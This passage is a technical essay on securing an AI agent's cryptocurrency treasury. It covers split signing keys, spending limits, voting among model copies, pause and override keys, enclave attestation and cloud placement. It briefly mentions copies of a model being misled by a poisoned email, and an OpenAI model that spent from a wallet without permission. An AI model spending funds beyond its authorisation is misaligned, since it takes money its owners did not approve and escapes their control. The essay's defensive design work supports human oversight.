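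An intruder can also exceed a daily limit if each shareholder counts only the payments it has signed itself. Suppose each of the five shareholders signs up to $10,000 a day, and every payment needs three of them. The intruder can send different payments to different groups of three. Each payment counts against three shareholders' allowances, so their combined $50,000 lets the intruder spend $16,667. If one shareholder is dishonest and ignores its limit, each payment needs only two of the four honest ones, and the intruder can spend $20,000. With two dishonest shareholders, the intruder can spend $30,000. The founders can prevent this by enforcing the limit in a smart-contract wallet, which keeps a single count. Shareholders could instead report every payment to one another before signing, but they would have to handle simultaneous requests carefully.

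Rules work less well for trades. An intruder could make the agent sell them an investment at half its market value, on an approved exchange and within every limit. To catch this, each holder of a key share needs a market price. If all five get it from the same website, whoever controls that website can make a bad trade look fair.

Somebody also has to update the rules when a contributor joins or leaves. With a 3-of-5 key, nobody should be able to edit more than two of the five policies.

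### Liquid: eleven signatures on a bad withdrawal

Separate checks don't help much if they all depend on the same faulty program. Liquid is a blockchain built by Blockstream, and its L-BTC tokens represent bitcoin that a federation of exchanges and infrastructure firms holds in reserve. Releasing that bitcoin requires signatures from 11 of the federation's 15 keys. On 6 September 2026, the federation paid out about 4,000 bitcoin, worth around $320 million, in exchange for L-BTC that had no bitcoin behind it.

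TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) explains how this probably happened. Liquid hides transaction amounts, so each one comes with a range proof showing that it lies within valid bounds. Without that check, somebody could create tokens from nothing. Checking the proofs is slow, so Elements, Liquid's validation software, stores the results for reuse. Outside analysts' reconstructions point to a flaw in that store, which may have let an invalid amount pass as already checked.

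The attacker created the counterfeit tokens at 13:53 UTC and requested the withdrawal at 14:06 through SideSwap, an approved operator. The federation paid at 14:28. According to Liquid's statement, quoted in Sawinyh (2026), *Liquid Network*, SideSwap's authorisation key was not compromised, "nor were any others". The signers' hardware protected the keys as intended, but it signed the withdrawal because Elements treated the counterfeit tokens as real.

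Mempool.space, a federation member that runs its own audit of the reserve, rejected the block containing the counterfeit tokens, while Blockstream accepted it. Protos attributes this observation to the Bitcoin developer Antoine Poinsot. One member's refusal couldn't have blocked the payment, because under an 11-of-15 rule five signers have to refuse.

A much simpler check, a daily limit, could have stopped the withdrawal if at least five signers had applied it. The payment took about 95% of the reserve, and each signer could have refused to release more than, say, 5% a day without checking any range proofs. Customers making large legitimate withdrawals would have to wait, which is a real drawback for a service that exists to move bitcoin quickly. The limit would barely inconvenience a treasury that pays contributors.

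The federation recovered most of the money because the attacker chose to return it, keeping nearly 600 BTC. The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026) reports that the attacker returned the rest after Blockstream said it had patched its bridge nodes.

### Letting copies of the agent vote

A policy can check that a payment is small and goes to a known contributor, but it can't check whether the contributor did the work. Someone who holds a key share and runs their own copy of the agent could have it read the invoice and judge whether the work was done. The copies then have to reach one decision even if some are faulty, a problem computer scientists call Byzantine agreement. A Byzantine fault can be any kind of misbehaviour, including sending contradictory votes to different machines.

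If messages can arrive arbitrarily late, tolerating f faulty copies takes at least 3f + 1 copies, the same minimum as for a key that must withstand f dishonest shareholders. Suppose there are only three copies, A, B and C, and one may be faulty. The faulty one may never answer, so the group has to be able to act on two votes. If C is faulty, it can vote with A to pay an invoice and with B to reject it, while a slow network keeps A and B from comparing their votes. With four copies, the group can require three votes, so any two sets of three voters share at least one honest copy.

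A typical protocol for four copies works like this:

1. One copy, the leader, proposes a payment and gives it the next number in a sequence.
2. Each copy sends the others the proposal it received for that number. Once a copy has three matching messages, counting its own, it knows that no different proposal can get three for the same number.
3. The copy announces that it is ready to commit. After three such announcements, the payment is final.

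The third step preserves the group's decision if the leader fails. The next leader has to collect reports from three copies, and at least one of them will be an honest copy with a record of any payment the group has already approved.

With five copies, the treasury needs four votes and can keep working with only one faulty copy, the same as with four copies. Two faulty copies could stop the voting but couldn't get contradictory decisions approved. The agent needs seven copies to keep running with two faulty ones. The signing threshold can stay at three of five if honest shareholders sign only what the vote has approved, because two thieves would still need a share from an honest shareholder.

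#### Language models that disagree

These protocols normally assume that the program is deterministic, so copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs in the same order reach the same result. Language models often choose their words partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, differences in hardware or server load can change how numbers round and occasionally change a word. Copies that look up a price at different moments may also get different prices.

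If five copies of the agent each choose at random among three equally attractive trades, four or more will pick the same one only 14% of the time. One copy should therefore make each proposal and send the others the same documents, so they only have to vote yes or no on a few exact fields, such as the recipient, amount and invoice number. Their explanations can differ as long as those fields match.

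Honest copies will still sometimes disagree. Suppose each has a 90% chance of approving a proper payment, independently of the others. At least four of the five will approve it 92% of the time, so about one proper payment in twelve will fail. Retries fix this but also give an attacker more attempts. If each copy has a 20% chance of approving a fraudulent payment, four or more will approve it only 0.67% of the time, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one approved. The shareholders should limit retries and refer repeated failures to a person.

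Real mistakes won't be independent either. Five copies of one model that read the same poisoned email may all make the same mistake, so the vote would add little protection. Different models would make different mistakes, but they would also disagree more often about ordinary payments. If all five copies call the same company's model over the internet, that company can influence every vote.

Voting therefore protects much better against a compromised machine than against a misleading document. For the treasury, fixed policies are probably enough for routine payments, and a person can approve anything unusual. Running five copies of the agent makes more sense when decisions are frequent, hard to express as rules, and too urgent to wait for a person's approval.

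### Why a split key is harder to revoke

At Binance, dividing the key also slowed the response. The authorisation the attackers had obtained on Ethereum stayed in force until the account signed a new one. Binance suspended withdrawals, but Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* explains that the authorisation was already on the blockchain and didn't depend on the company's withdrawal system. According to Mynavi News, multi-party computation meant that Binance couldn't use a single key to revoke the authorisation immediately.

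Binance's team had to devise a special procedure to cancel the authorisation, which remained active until 00:10 UTC, almost four hours after the thieves first used it. Crypto Valley Journal reports that in the meantime the thieves emptied the account several more times as new deposits arrived, without needing another signature.

The treasury would have the same problem. If no single party can take the key, no single party can revoke what the key has authorised, unless the founders provide a way. TRM recommends a tested revocation process that the exchange has approved in advance. Each shareholder's policy could allow a revocation at any founder's request, since cancelling a contract's access doesn't send money to anyone. The shareholders should keep signing revocations even while they refuse all payments, because a contract that already has access could otherwise keep taking funds.

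### Five ways to stop the agent

| Method | Who holds the power | How fast it works | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders refuse to sign | Any n − t + 1 of them, which is three for the treasury | Seconds if automatic, hours if somebody has to reach people | Three shareholders could demand a ransom |
| Override key in a contract wallet | Whoever holds the override key | One transaction, often under a minute | A thief could use it to replace the agent's key and take the money |
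| Spending limits and expiring authority | Whoever sets the limits and renews the authority | Limits apply at once, and the authority ends on its expiry date | The holder could stop renewing it, or raise the limits for a thief |
| Timed release to an administrator | The administrator, after the waiting period | Days or weeks | The administrator could cause the failure that opens the way |
| Withholding rotated keys | Whoever runs the key service or controls the refresh | At the next rotation | The operator could shut out honest machines |

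#### Refusing to sign

Refusal needs no extra keys or contracts, but people can be slow to coordinate. In October 2022, thieves exploited BNB Chain, which Binance launched, and the chain's team later wrote that it had to contact validators one by one to halt the network. There were 26 active validators and 44 in total, in different time zones, according to CryptoNewz's *Binance CEO Says They’re Closer to Identifying Hacker Behind $570,000,000 Exploit*. The treasury has only five shareholders, but three could easily be asleep at the same time. An automatic halt like THORChain's is faster but responds only to events that its designers anticipated.

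Refusal also can't stop a thief who already has three shares. It can't recall a signed payment either, even one the blockchain hasn't confirmed yet.

#### An override key

A smart-contract wallet can stop a thief who can sign as the agent. The contract holds the money and accepts the agent's signature as one way to spend it, but a separate override key can pause payments or install a new agent key. The founders can use the override key without help from anyone who holds a share of the old agent key.

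An override key that can replace the agent's signing key is as dangerous as the signing key itself, so the founders could split the override powers between two sets of keys. One set can only pause the wallet, which it does immediately. The other can replace the agent's key, but only with several founders' approval and after two days' public notice. If someone stole the second set, the founders could use the first to pause the wallet during those two days.

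The founders need a wallet that has been a contract from the start, rather than an ordinary Ethereum account that gains these features through EIP-7702. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, notes that EIP-7702 can give an existing account features such as social recovery, in which chosen people help restore access, without changing its address. But the account's original key can still make ordinary payments and replace the authorised contract, so a thief with three shares could bypass the override.

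These measures don't stop a thief from signing false payment notices, so people who read the notices need a public registry where the founders can mark the old key as revoked.

#### Limits and expiry dates

A spending limit enforced by the contract works even if nobody notices that the signing key has been stolen. If the contract allows $10,000 a day and the agent's authority expires every Sunday, a thief with the whole key can take at most $70,000 before somebody has to renew that authority. If only the holders of the key shares enforced the limit, it would not affect the thief, who can sign without them.

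The authorisation at Binance had no expiry date. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, described it as a "never-expiring, full-access token" in WUWM's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The feature's designers made authorisations last so that users wouldn't have to renew them constantly. That is reasonable for a personal wallet, but an agent can easily request a renewal every week.

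Live Trading News describes a commercial design in which an institution signs a credential for each agent. The credential can set a maximum payment, a daily total and a list of recipients, and it must have an expiry date. The agent needs a new credential from the institution to widen its authority. The article promotes the product, so it is weak evidence of how well the software works, but the arrangement is sensible. The main danger is that someone who renews the same credential every Sunday may stop checking what the agent did that week.

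#### Timed release

A timed release mainly serves to recover money after key holders have lost their keys. TEE_HEE's credentials went to its administrator after seven days whether or not anything had gone wrong. On Liquid, two of three backup keys can move coins, but only after the coins have sat unmoved for 8,064 blocks, about 56 days. This did not stop the September 2026 attack, because the attacker needed only 36 minutes from creating the tokens to receiving the bitcoin.

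The timer can also open the emergency route at the wrong time, as happened with Liquid in 2020 because its signers' software and hardware modules used inconsistent waiting periods. Blockstream's marketing director told CoinDesk (2020) that the funds were "always safe". James Prestwich, a critic of the system, objected that Liquid's security had come to depend on trusting the company. Both could be right, since nobody appears to have misused the backup keys, but users had chosen a federation to avoid trusting one company. If the treasury has a timed release, the founders should set an alarm to go off well before it opens.

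#### Withholding new keys

A key service can refuse to give a suspect machine the next epoch's key. This protects the agent's stored records, but an intruder who has already copied a signing key can still sign with it.

Split keys make withholding more useful. If machine 2 looks compromised, the other four shareholders can refresh their shares without it, and its old share will no longer work with theirs. The treasury then has only four working shares until the founders add a replacement. Whoever decides which machines to leave out could also replace honest shareholders with their own, so at least three of the five shareholders should have to agree to the decision.

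#### Freezes by outsiders

Companies that issue tokens can sometimes freeze stolen money. After the Binance theft, Tether, Circle and two other issuers froze about $2.67 billion of stablecoins, according to a TRM analysis quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. A council that oversees the Arbitrum network froze additional funds. But the thieves still had over 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. They had sold some stablecoins at 12% to 26% below the market price to get rid of them before issuers could freeze them.

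A treasury that keeps its money in stablecoins therefore has a better chance of getting some of it back. The issuer could also freeze the agent's own account, so the founders should count the issuer among the parties that can stop the agent.

### Independence and accountability

Some developers want to prove that they can't control their agent. Outsiders who deposit money with it may worry that its developer will freeze their funds, perhaps under pressure from a competitor or a government. Nobody can force a developer to use a power the developer doesn't have. An agent that publishes information a government wants to suppress may be useful only if its developers can't switch it off.

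From this point of view, even a well-meant emergency halt is a problem. When Binance announced in 2022 that it would "turn off" BNB Chain, Fortune's *binance gets hacked what it means for the crypto industry* (2022) contrasted this with Bitcoin, which no company could shut down for a few hours. Binance presented the halt as cooperation between independent operators, but according to Fortune, one of its earlier tweets had made this hard to believe. The team had to call the validators individually, so the validators had some power to refuse. Still, a user could reasonably conclude that the company's wishes had decided the matter.

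The opposing view is that if nobody can halt an agent, nobody is answerable for what it does. If the treasury agent starts paying one contributor twice every night, the others will expect the founders to intervene, since the founders chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave it the money. If they deliberately built it so that they couldn't stop it, they may be able to say truthfully that they couldn't prevent the later payments, but they are still responsible for building it that way. A court could order them to repay the loss, but ordering them to stop the payments would have no effect.

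The OpenAI model that spent from a wallet without permission shows that an agent may need to be stopped even if nobody has attacked it.

Much of this disagreement is about two different powers, deciding what is signed and stopping the agent. Readers of the treasury's notices want to know that the founders can't forge one, and contributors want to know that the founders can't take the money. Founders who can only pause the agent can give both assurances, but they can't promise that it will keep running. The treasury's founders lose little by giving up that promise, whereas the publisher of suppressed information may lose its whole purpose. If its creators gave up the power to pause it, they would have to rely on strict limits set in advance and accept that they can't correct a harm they failed to foresee.

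A founder who can only veto individual payments could still steer the agent by rejecting each one until it proposes the payment that founder wants. The contract can reduce this danger by allowing only a complete pause that everyone can see and that ends automatically. A founder could still threaten to pause the agent again, so the others need a way to remove that founder's key.

### Giving more people the power to halt

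A wrongful blockchain payment is usually final, while a wrongful pause mostly causes delay, so the founders can require three shares to spend but let any one of the five pause the wallet. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each founder's pause key, the chance of losing at least one is 22.6%. The chance would be the same if each founder held a full copy of the signing key, but a thief could use a full copy to empty the treasury and can use a pause key only to hold up payments.

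Wider access also makes it much faster to halt the agent. If each of the five founders has a 50% chance of answering the phone at night, the chance of reaching at least three is 50%, but the chance of reaching at least one is 97%.

Lifting a pause early should require three founders, because otherwise a thief with one founder's key could lift every pause. The pause could end after 24 hours unless three founders extend it, and the contract could let each founder pause only once a month. A disgruntled founder, or a thief with one founder's key, could then halt the treasury for one day a month until the other founders removed that key.

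A day's delay can still be expensive for an agent that trades. If the treasury has borrowed against its investments and the market falls, a paused agent can't add money to stop the lender from selling them. Someone who had bet on that sale could profit by triggering the pause. The contract should therefore let a paused agent repay existing loans and cancel authorisations. The lender's address should be fixed in advance so that a thief can't disguise a withdrawal as a repayment.

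## One cloud provider, several, or an open network

The founders still have to choose who will run the five machines that hold the shares of the treasury's 3-of-5 signing key. They could rent all five from one cloud company, in several of its data centres. They could split the shares 2/2/1 among three cloud companies, with a separate account at each. Or they could use an open network, where anyone who meets the published conditions can run a machine, and have five of its operators hold one share each.

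| | One cloud | Three clouds | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an insider | One well-placed employee may reach all five shares | Insiders at two companies have to collude | Three operators have to collude, or one person has to run three machines |
| Legal compulsion | One order to one company | Orders to two companies, perhaps from the same court | Orders to three operators, perhaps in different countries |
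| Outage | A failure across the company's systems can stop the agent | Signing survives the loss of any one cloud | Signing survives two failures, unless the operators share a host |
| Account suspension | Stops the agent | Costs at most two shares | No cloud account of the founders' to suspend, but the network may expel operators |
| Physical security | Strong | Strong | Varies, and outsiders often can't check it |
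| Delay per signature | Milliseconds within one region | Milliseconds within one city, perhaps half a second between continents | Perhaps half a second |
| Cost | Lowest | Higher, mostly in staff time | The network's fees, plus the work of vetting operators |
| Ease of audit | One kind of attestation | Up to three kinds | Public rules, but somebody has to find out who the operators are |

The last two columns assume that the companies or operators are independent of one another, which the founders have to check for themselves.

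### What each provider's attestation proves

The shareholders need to know which program a machine is running and, since the hardware attacks of 2025, whose building it is in. AWS makes both easy to check. The attestation for its Nitro enclaves is a single document whose signature traces back to AWS, and only AWS can issue one. But AWS's own hypervisor provides the isolation, without encrypted memory, so the founders have to trust AWS with any share they keep there. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an analyst at Ritual, argues that this is the cleanest design among the three large clouds, since customers have to trust the operator at all three anyway.

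On Azure, Microsoft runs its own software layer, called a paravisor, inside the protected virtual machine. The hardware measures the paravisor, which then measures the customer's operating system and reports the result through a virtual TPM. The TPM's certificate traces back to Microsoft, which shows that the machine is in Azure. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches the running copy.

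Google passes on Intel's standard TDX quote without a layer of this kind, and as of mid-2026 the quote didn't show where the machine was. Google publishes its virtual machine firmware as a finished program, and the Ritual analyst pointed out that he could run it in his basement and get a quote that looked just like one from a Google data centre.

Google has since closed much of this gap. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry of the chips in its servers. A verifier looks up the chip ID from the quote's certificate to find the server's region and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates. The lookup will fail if an attacker forges a quote with a key from a server at home. Google also puts a hash of the virtual machine's project, zone and instance numbers into the quote, so the treasury's shareholders can require a particular virtual machine.

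Flashbots, which builds enclave-based services for Ethereum, has already added the check to its verification library. It would still prefer Intel's platform ownership endorsements, because any host can adopt them, whereas the registry covers only Google. A smart contract also can't look up a web page on its own.

The registry doesn't show what Google's firmware does, because Google hasn't published the source. Google's host software also supplies each virtual machine with ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs. The machine's kernel runs these programs with access to all its memory, including the encrypted part. The Ritual analyst found that Google published no signed reference values for the tables, so a verifier couldn't tell a normal table from one that copies a key share.

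Google's virtual machines have a virtual TPM too. On AMD machines, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the processor signs only the measurements taken at launch, and the TPM covers the bootloader, kernel and later software. On Google's Intel machines, dstack, the enclave system that Phala develops, links the processor's statement to the TPM's. According to Phala's *Attestation integration*, dstack hashes the Intel quote and includes the hash in its request to the TPM. This proves that the requester had the Intel quote, but doesn't by itself prove that both statements came from the same machine, so Rezabek and colleagues also compare what the processor and the TPM have recorded.

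Google's managed service, Confidential Space, is easier to check. It runs packaged programs (containers) and issues a token signed by Google. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that customers could have Intel's verification service check the environment before a key is released, so they no longer depend on Google to examine its own machines. The security firm NCC Group (2025) had reviewed the combination of Confidential Space, TDX and Intel's verifier and found no major vulnerabilities. Google still houses and controls the machine.

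OVH and OpenMetal rent out bare metal, meaning whole servers with nothing of the provider's own in the attestation chain. KRAB Framework's comparison *Platform Baselines* (2026) concludes that only bare metal currently gives customers an unbroken record from the firmware to the application. But bare metal gives them no evidence of where the server is. As of mid-2026, a quote from an OVH server looked the same as one from a server on an attacker's premises, and neither company signed ownership endorsements.

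| Provider | Who vouches for the program | Does it show whose building the machine is in? | What the customer can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS | Yes | AWS's own hypervisor, on which all the isolation depends |
| Azure | Intel or AMD for Microsoft's layer, and that layer for the rest | Yes | Whether Microsoft's layer matches its published source |
| Google Cloud with TDX | Intel | Yes, through the new registry | What the firmware does |
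| OVH, OpenMetal | Intel or AMD | No | Who has the machine |

### Guards and insiders

Large cloud providers guard their data centres well. The Ritual analyst lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at a Google data centre. To fit an interposer there, an attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and get the data out, and several people would probably have to know.

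He worries more about the methods that are harder to notice. An employee with access to the firmware or the ACPI tables could change the software on many machines at once, perhaps without entering the building. If all five shares are at that company, one such employee may be able to take the key. If the shares are split 2/2/1 across three companies, the same employee gets at most two.

In an open network, every operator has physical access to their own machine and plenty of time to fit an interposer. The founders therefore have to assume that each operator can read the share they keep. That is tolerable with a 3-of-5 key if the five operators are strangers to one another, but if three of them are the same person, that person can sign alone.

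### A power cut in London

On 20 October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the electricity to a Google data centre in London. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site normally has two supplies, but staff had disconnected one for repairs. The system that should have started the generators detected voltage on the disconnected line, classified the supply as healthy, and left the generators off. The batteries ran down within minutes.

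The site housed one of the London region's three zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail separately. The machines were without power for about 80 minutes, but engineers then had to restore the storage systems without losing data, so most customers waited until early afternoon. Google puts the outage at 6 hours and 8 minutes. The other two zones kept their power but were strained by the displaced work, and some customers couldn't move their machines there because no capacity was left.

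| Where the five shares were | Shares lost | Could the treasury sign? |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud, all in the failed zone | Five | No, for about six hours |
| One cloud, 2/2/1 across the three London zones | One or two | Probably, but replacing a lost machine would have been difficult |
| Three clouds, 2/2/1 | At most two | Yes |
| Open network, one share per operator | One for each operator renting in that zone | Only if no more than two of them rented there |

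The last row is hard to predict because operators don't always disclose where they rent servers. Banks have the same problem. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked in ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026) how many payment firms know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

Two zones can also fail together. In May 2026, lightning disrupted the cooling at an Azure region and shut down machines in two zones in an outage that lasted 22 hours, according to the tracker quoted in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). In March, drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (2026) reports that two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates went offline, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*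 (2026) reports that AWS told customers to expect a prolonged recovery. A 2/2/1 layout across three zones loses three or four shares when two zones fail, so founders who stay with one cloud should at least use several regions.

Separate regions still share the systems that manage them. On 12 June 2025, Google inserted a policy with blank fields into a database that copied it around the world within seconds. The policy crashed a control program in every region, according to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025). The crash did not directly affect machines already running, as BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes, but customers had trouble with logins, permissions and other management functions.

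AWS had a similar failure that October, confined mostly to one region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left a central database without an internet address. Existing virtual machines in northern Virginia kept running, but attempts to start new ones failed or hit errors for 14 hours. Some customers, including a few groups outside the region, couldn't sign in to the management console.

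Five running enclaves would have kept signing through both failures, but another problem during the same hours could have been dangerous. If two of the treasury's machines had already failed, the founders couldn't have replaced them in Virginia that night, and losing one more would have stopped the agent. If the founders had suspected a theft, they might not have been able to log in and shut anything down. With three clouds, they could have started a replacement at another company, provided they had already approved a spare chip there.

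The tracker recorded 18 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026. A treasury that pays contributors could wait out any of the outages described here, but an agent that has to keep a loan from being liquidated could not.

An account suspension can last much longer than an outage, because the company must agree to restore the account. A billing dispute or a mistaken fraud alert could shut down all five machines at one cloud, much as Multichain's operators lost every server when they lost access to one account. Using three companies solves this only if the accounts are separate. If the founders pay all three with one card, or recover all three passwords through one mailbox, a problem with that card or mailbox could affect all five shares at once.

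### Secret orders and American clouds

AWS, Microsoft and Google are all American and together have more than 60% of the cloud market (Curry, 2025, *Massive AWS Outage Affects Snapchat and Canva*). Founders who pick these three providers therefore put all five shares within reach of the US government.

The United States can demand data in secret in several ways. One is the national security letter, which the Ritual analyst defines as a demand for records that forbids the provider to tell the customer. He says the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, and that anyone holding one will probably get everything through the provider's legal team. But his definition covers only records, and a key share in an enclave's memory isn't a record the provider keeps. Extracting it would mean attacking the customer's machine.

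Another is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. The government can require communications and remote computing providers to assist, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but a court had already approved another year of collection, so collection continues until March 2027. The ruling was still secret in late October. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to a privacy advocate cited in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). As of 18 November, Congress hadn't settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence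 bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

ODNI's *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the US intelligence agencies' own statistical report, estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before. The permitted subjects are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and narcotics, so a small treasury is an unlikely target. The law covers collecting communications, and it is much less clear whether an agency could use it to make a provider extract a key share from an enclave.

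If a provider did have to help, it would be well placed to do so, because it controls the hypervisor, the firmware updates and the network around the enclave. The Ritual analyst adds, as speculation, that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they make. If so, a government that compelled both the cloud provider and the chip maker would have everything it needed to defeat the enclave. Moving to a European host would remove only the American cloud provider, since Intel and AMD are also American.

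Dionna Glaze, who did much of the work on making Google's firmware checkable before she left for Apple, is less worried. She thinks enclaves exist to make forced disclosure "technically too expensive", and that a cloud company has strong reasons not to spy on its customers, because a single whistleblower could ruin the business. The analyst accepts this for one company under one legal system but doubts that it holds for a machine in another country.

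Three American clouds are one failure domain if a government orders them to stop service. A government that puts the treasury on a sanctions list could require all three companies to close the treasury's accounts, which is easy for them and needs no attack on an enclave. The clouds are less clearly one failure domain if the government orders them to hand over key shares. It would have to compel at least two companies, each with its own lawyers and engineers, and more people would know. That is still better than using one cloud, where a single secret order would be enough.

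Founders who take this risk seriously should apply the placement rule they use for providers to governments too. At most two shares should be under any one government, and the shares should be spread across at least three governments, for instance with two shares at American clouds, two at a European host and one in Asia. The drawback is weaker evidence of custody. A European bare-metal host such as OVH may be harder for an American court to reach, but its attestations don't yet show that it has the machine, so the founders would need a signed endorsement or a visit.

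### Open membership and approved membership

An open network has advantages for an agent that somebody powerful may want to stop. No company can turn the agent away as a customer. The operators can be spread across many countries and hosts, and anybody can read the rules for joining. A network can also have far more holders of key shares than a small organisation could recruit.

Openness also lets one attacker join many times under different names, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose the network picks five machines at random to keep the treasury's shares, and picks a new five every week. If the attacker runs a fraction p of a large network's machines, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least three of the five are theirs:

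| Attacker's part of the network | Chance in one draw | Chance at least once in 52 weekly draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 96% |
| One third | 21% | Almost certain |

The attacker needs to succeed only once, because old shares that can still be combined reveal the key even after the network has moved it to other machines. Frequent reshuffling therefore helps this kind of attacker, although it hinders one who breaks into machines slowly.

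Larger groups solve the problem. With a 100-of-150 key, an attacker who runs a third of the network has less than one chance in a trillion of getting 100 places in a draw. Such a large group is practical if many users share it, as they do on Chainflip, but their shared key then protects much more money, and all 150 machines may run the same flawed program.

An open network can also be concentrated. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of a network that anyone may join but whose members all rent from Google in the United States. Admission rules can lead to such concentration. Secret Network, the private-contract blockchain, now admits machines hosted on Azure without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, while any other machine must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. This is a sensible defence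 against forged attestations, but it makes Azure the easiest place to join from.

Like Secret, every other network that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks checks more than the attestation. The WireTap paper had advised networks not to let arbitrary parties become trusted members. Marlin comes closer to open membership by accepting operators with AWS's Nitro enclaves, but AWS then vouches for all of them.

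Voters on the Internet Computer, a blockchain that runs ordinary programs as well as payments, decide whether to admit each new operator, based on a proposal that includes a hash of the operator's identity details. The network declared its planned set of machines complete in December 2023. One reader of the Ritual post argued that this vetting can make a network less concentrated, because without it one party could fill the network with its own machines. The table above supports that argument. The analyst agreed that approval by existing members could count as a form of endorsement, but noted that only one of the network's 49 subnets, the groups of machines that run programs together, was testing enclaves. On the others, each key share is protected mainly by its holder's honesty, so the quality of the vetting matters a great deal.

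For the treasury, approved operators with known identities are safer than anonymous ones. The founders lose some independence, because whoever votes on membership could in principle admit three of their own friends as operators.

### Speed and cost

Signing speed depends more on the distance between shareholders than on the number of companies hosting them. Several clouds have data centres in the same large cities, and shareholders there can complete FROST's two rounds in milliseconds. Putting them on different continents takes perhaps half a second per signature but protects against a regional disaster. A trading agent could compromise by keeping three shareholders close together at different companies and the other two far away, so that it normally signs quickly and still has spares.

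Nitro enclaves handle heavy traffic poorly because all of it passes through a program on the host, and Ritual found that performance dropped badly. This shouldn't be a problem for an enclave that holds a key share, since signing messages are tiny. IPTF, an Ethereum group that writes guidance for institutions, warns that attestation and policy checks also slow an enclave down. It considers the approach suitable for treasuries but not for very high-frequency trading.

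Renting five small machines costs about the same whether they come from one company or three. Using three mostly adds work, because the team must learn several kinds of attestation, keep several lists of approved measurements and test each update on every platform. dstack, by Zhou and colleagues, reduces this work, which is a real help to a small team. A developer describes a program once, and dstack's tools package it for Google's virtual machines or for Nitro. The program then requests its keys through the same local interface on both. But all five machines then depend on dstack, so one flaw in it could undo the separation the founders wanted from using three clouds.

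A smart contract needs about 63 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, to verify a Nitro attestation, compared with four to five million for an Intel quote. The treasury would pay this only when it admits a new machine, so the difference needn't influence the choice of cloud.

### How much money justifies which arrangement

The Ritual analyst recommends endorsed clouds for now. He calls Azure, Nitro and Confidential Space "fine if you want something solid right now", Google's ordinary TDX machines the most promising, and dstack on Phala's cloud workable, though it ties the customer to one vendor. The critic who summed this up as trusting the clouds also complained that the first half of the post had explained why nobody should, especially if the attacker might be a government. The analyst replied that he had openly conceded the government risk. His recommendation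 doesn't remove that risk, which he sees as a reason to develop hardware that resists physical attack. He proposed endorsements from other hosts to address a separate problem, the dependence on a few large clouds.

The critic is right about an agent that keeps its whole key in one enclave, because endorsement replaces trust in a chip with trust in a company and the government with power over it. If the key is split among three companies, the founders have to trust only that no two of the companies will act together against them. The analyst mentions multi-party computation as the remedy for compelled access but doesn't cover its design in his post, so he and the critic were arguing mostly about unsplit secrets.

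Others think one company is enough. In *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, the respondent who recommended AWS's key service as the simpler and cheaper choice also argued that its encrypted keys would be useless to an intruder. That is true if the intruder steals only the database, but an intruder with a stolen login can request signatures.

A rough calculation shows when the login is worth worrying about. Suppose an attacker or insider has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one cloud account, independently of the others. With one cloud, the yearly risk to the money is 1%. With the 2/2/1 layout it is 0.03%, because the attacker needs two accounts. (This ignores break-ins at single machines and flaws that all the machines share.) If three clouds cost an extra $20,000 a year in staff time, they pay for themselves when

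amount at risk > $20,000 ÷ (1% − 0.03%), or about $2.1 million

If the chance of losing an account is 5%, the break-even falls to about $470,000. These inputs are guesses, and founders who couldn't survive the loss should switch below the break-even. Only the funds the agent's key can move are at risk. If a contract wallet caps a theft at $70,000, as in the earlier example, three clouds would save an average of $680 a year.

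IPTF recommends a similar limit but gives no figures. It would limit a single enclave to pilot projects and keys for day-to-day operations, and expects institutions to split anything larger across operators and hardware makers. For keys that control other people's money, it considers one operator insufficient, because users can't check the enclave independently and the operator alone can halt signing.

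| What the agent's key can reach | Suitable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred thousand dollars of the owners' own money | One cloud's key service, with strict spending limits | More providers would cost more than they save |
| From there to several million dollars, or smaller sums belonging to other people | Three clouds, 2/2/1, with separate accounts and administrators | No one company can take the money or stop the agent |
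| Tens of millions, or any treasury that a government may oppose | Shares under at least three governments, on machines with signed endorsements | Three American clouds may all have to obey one order |
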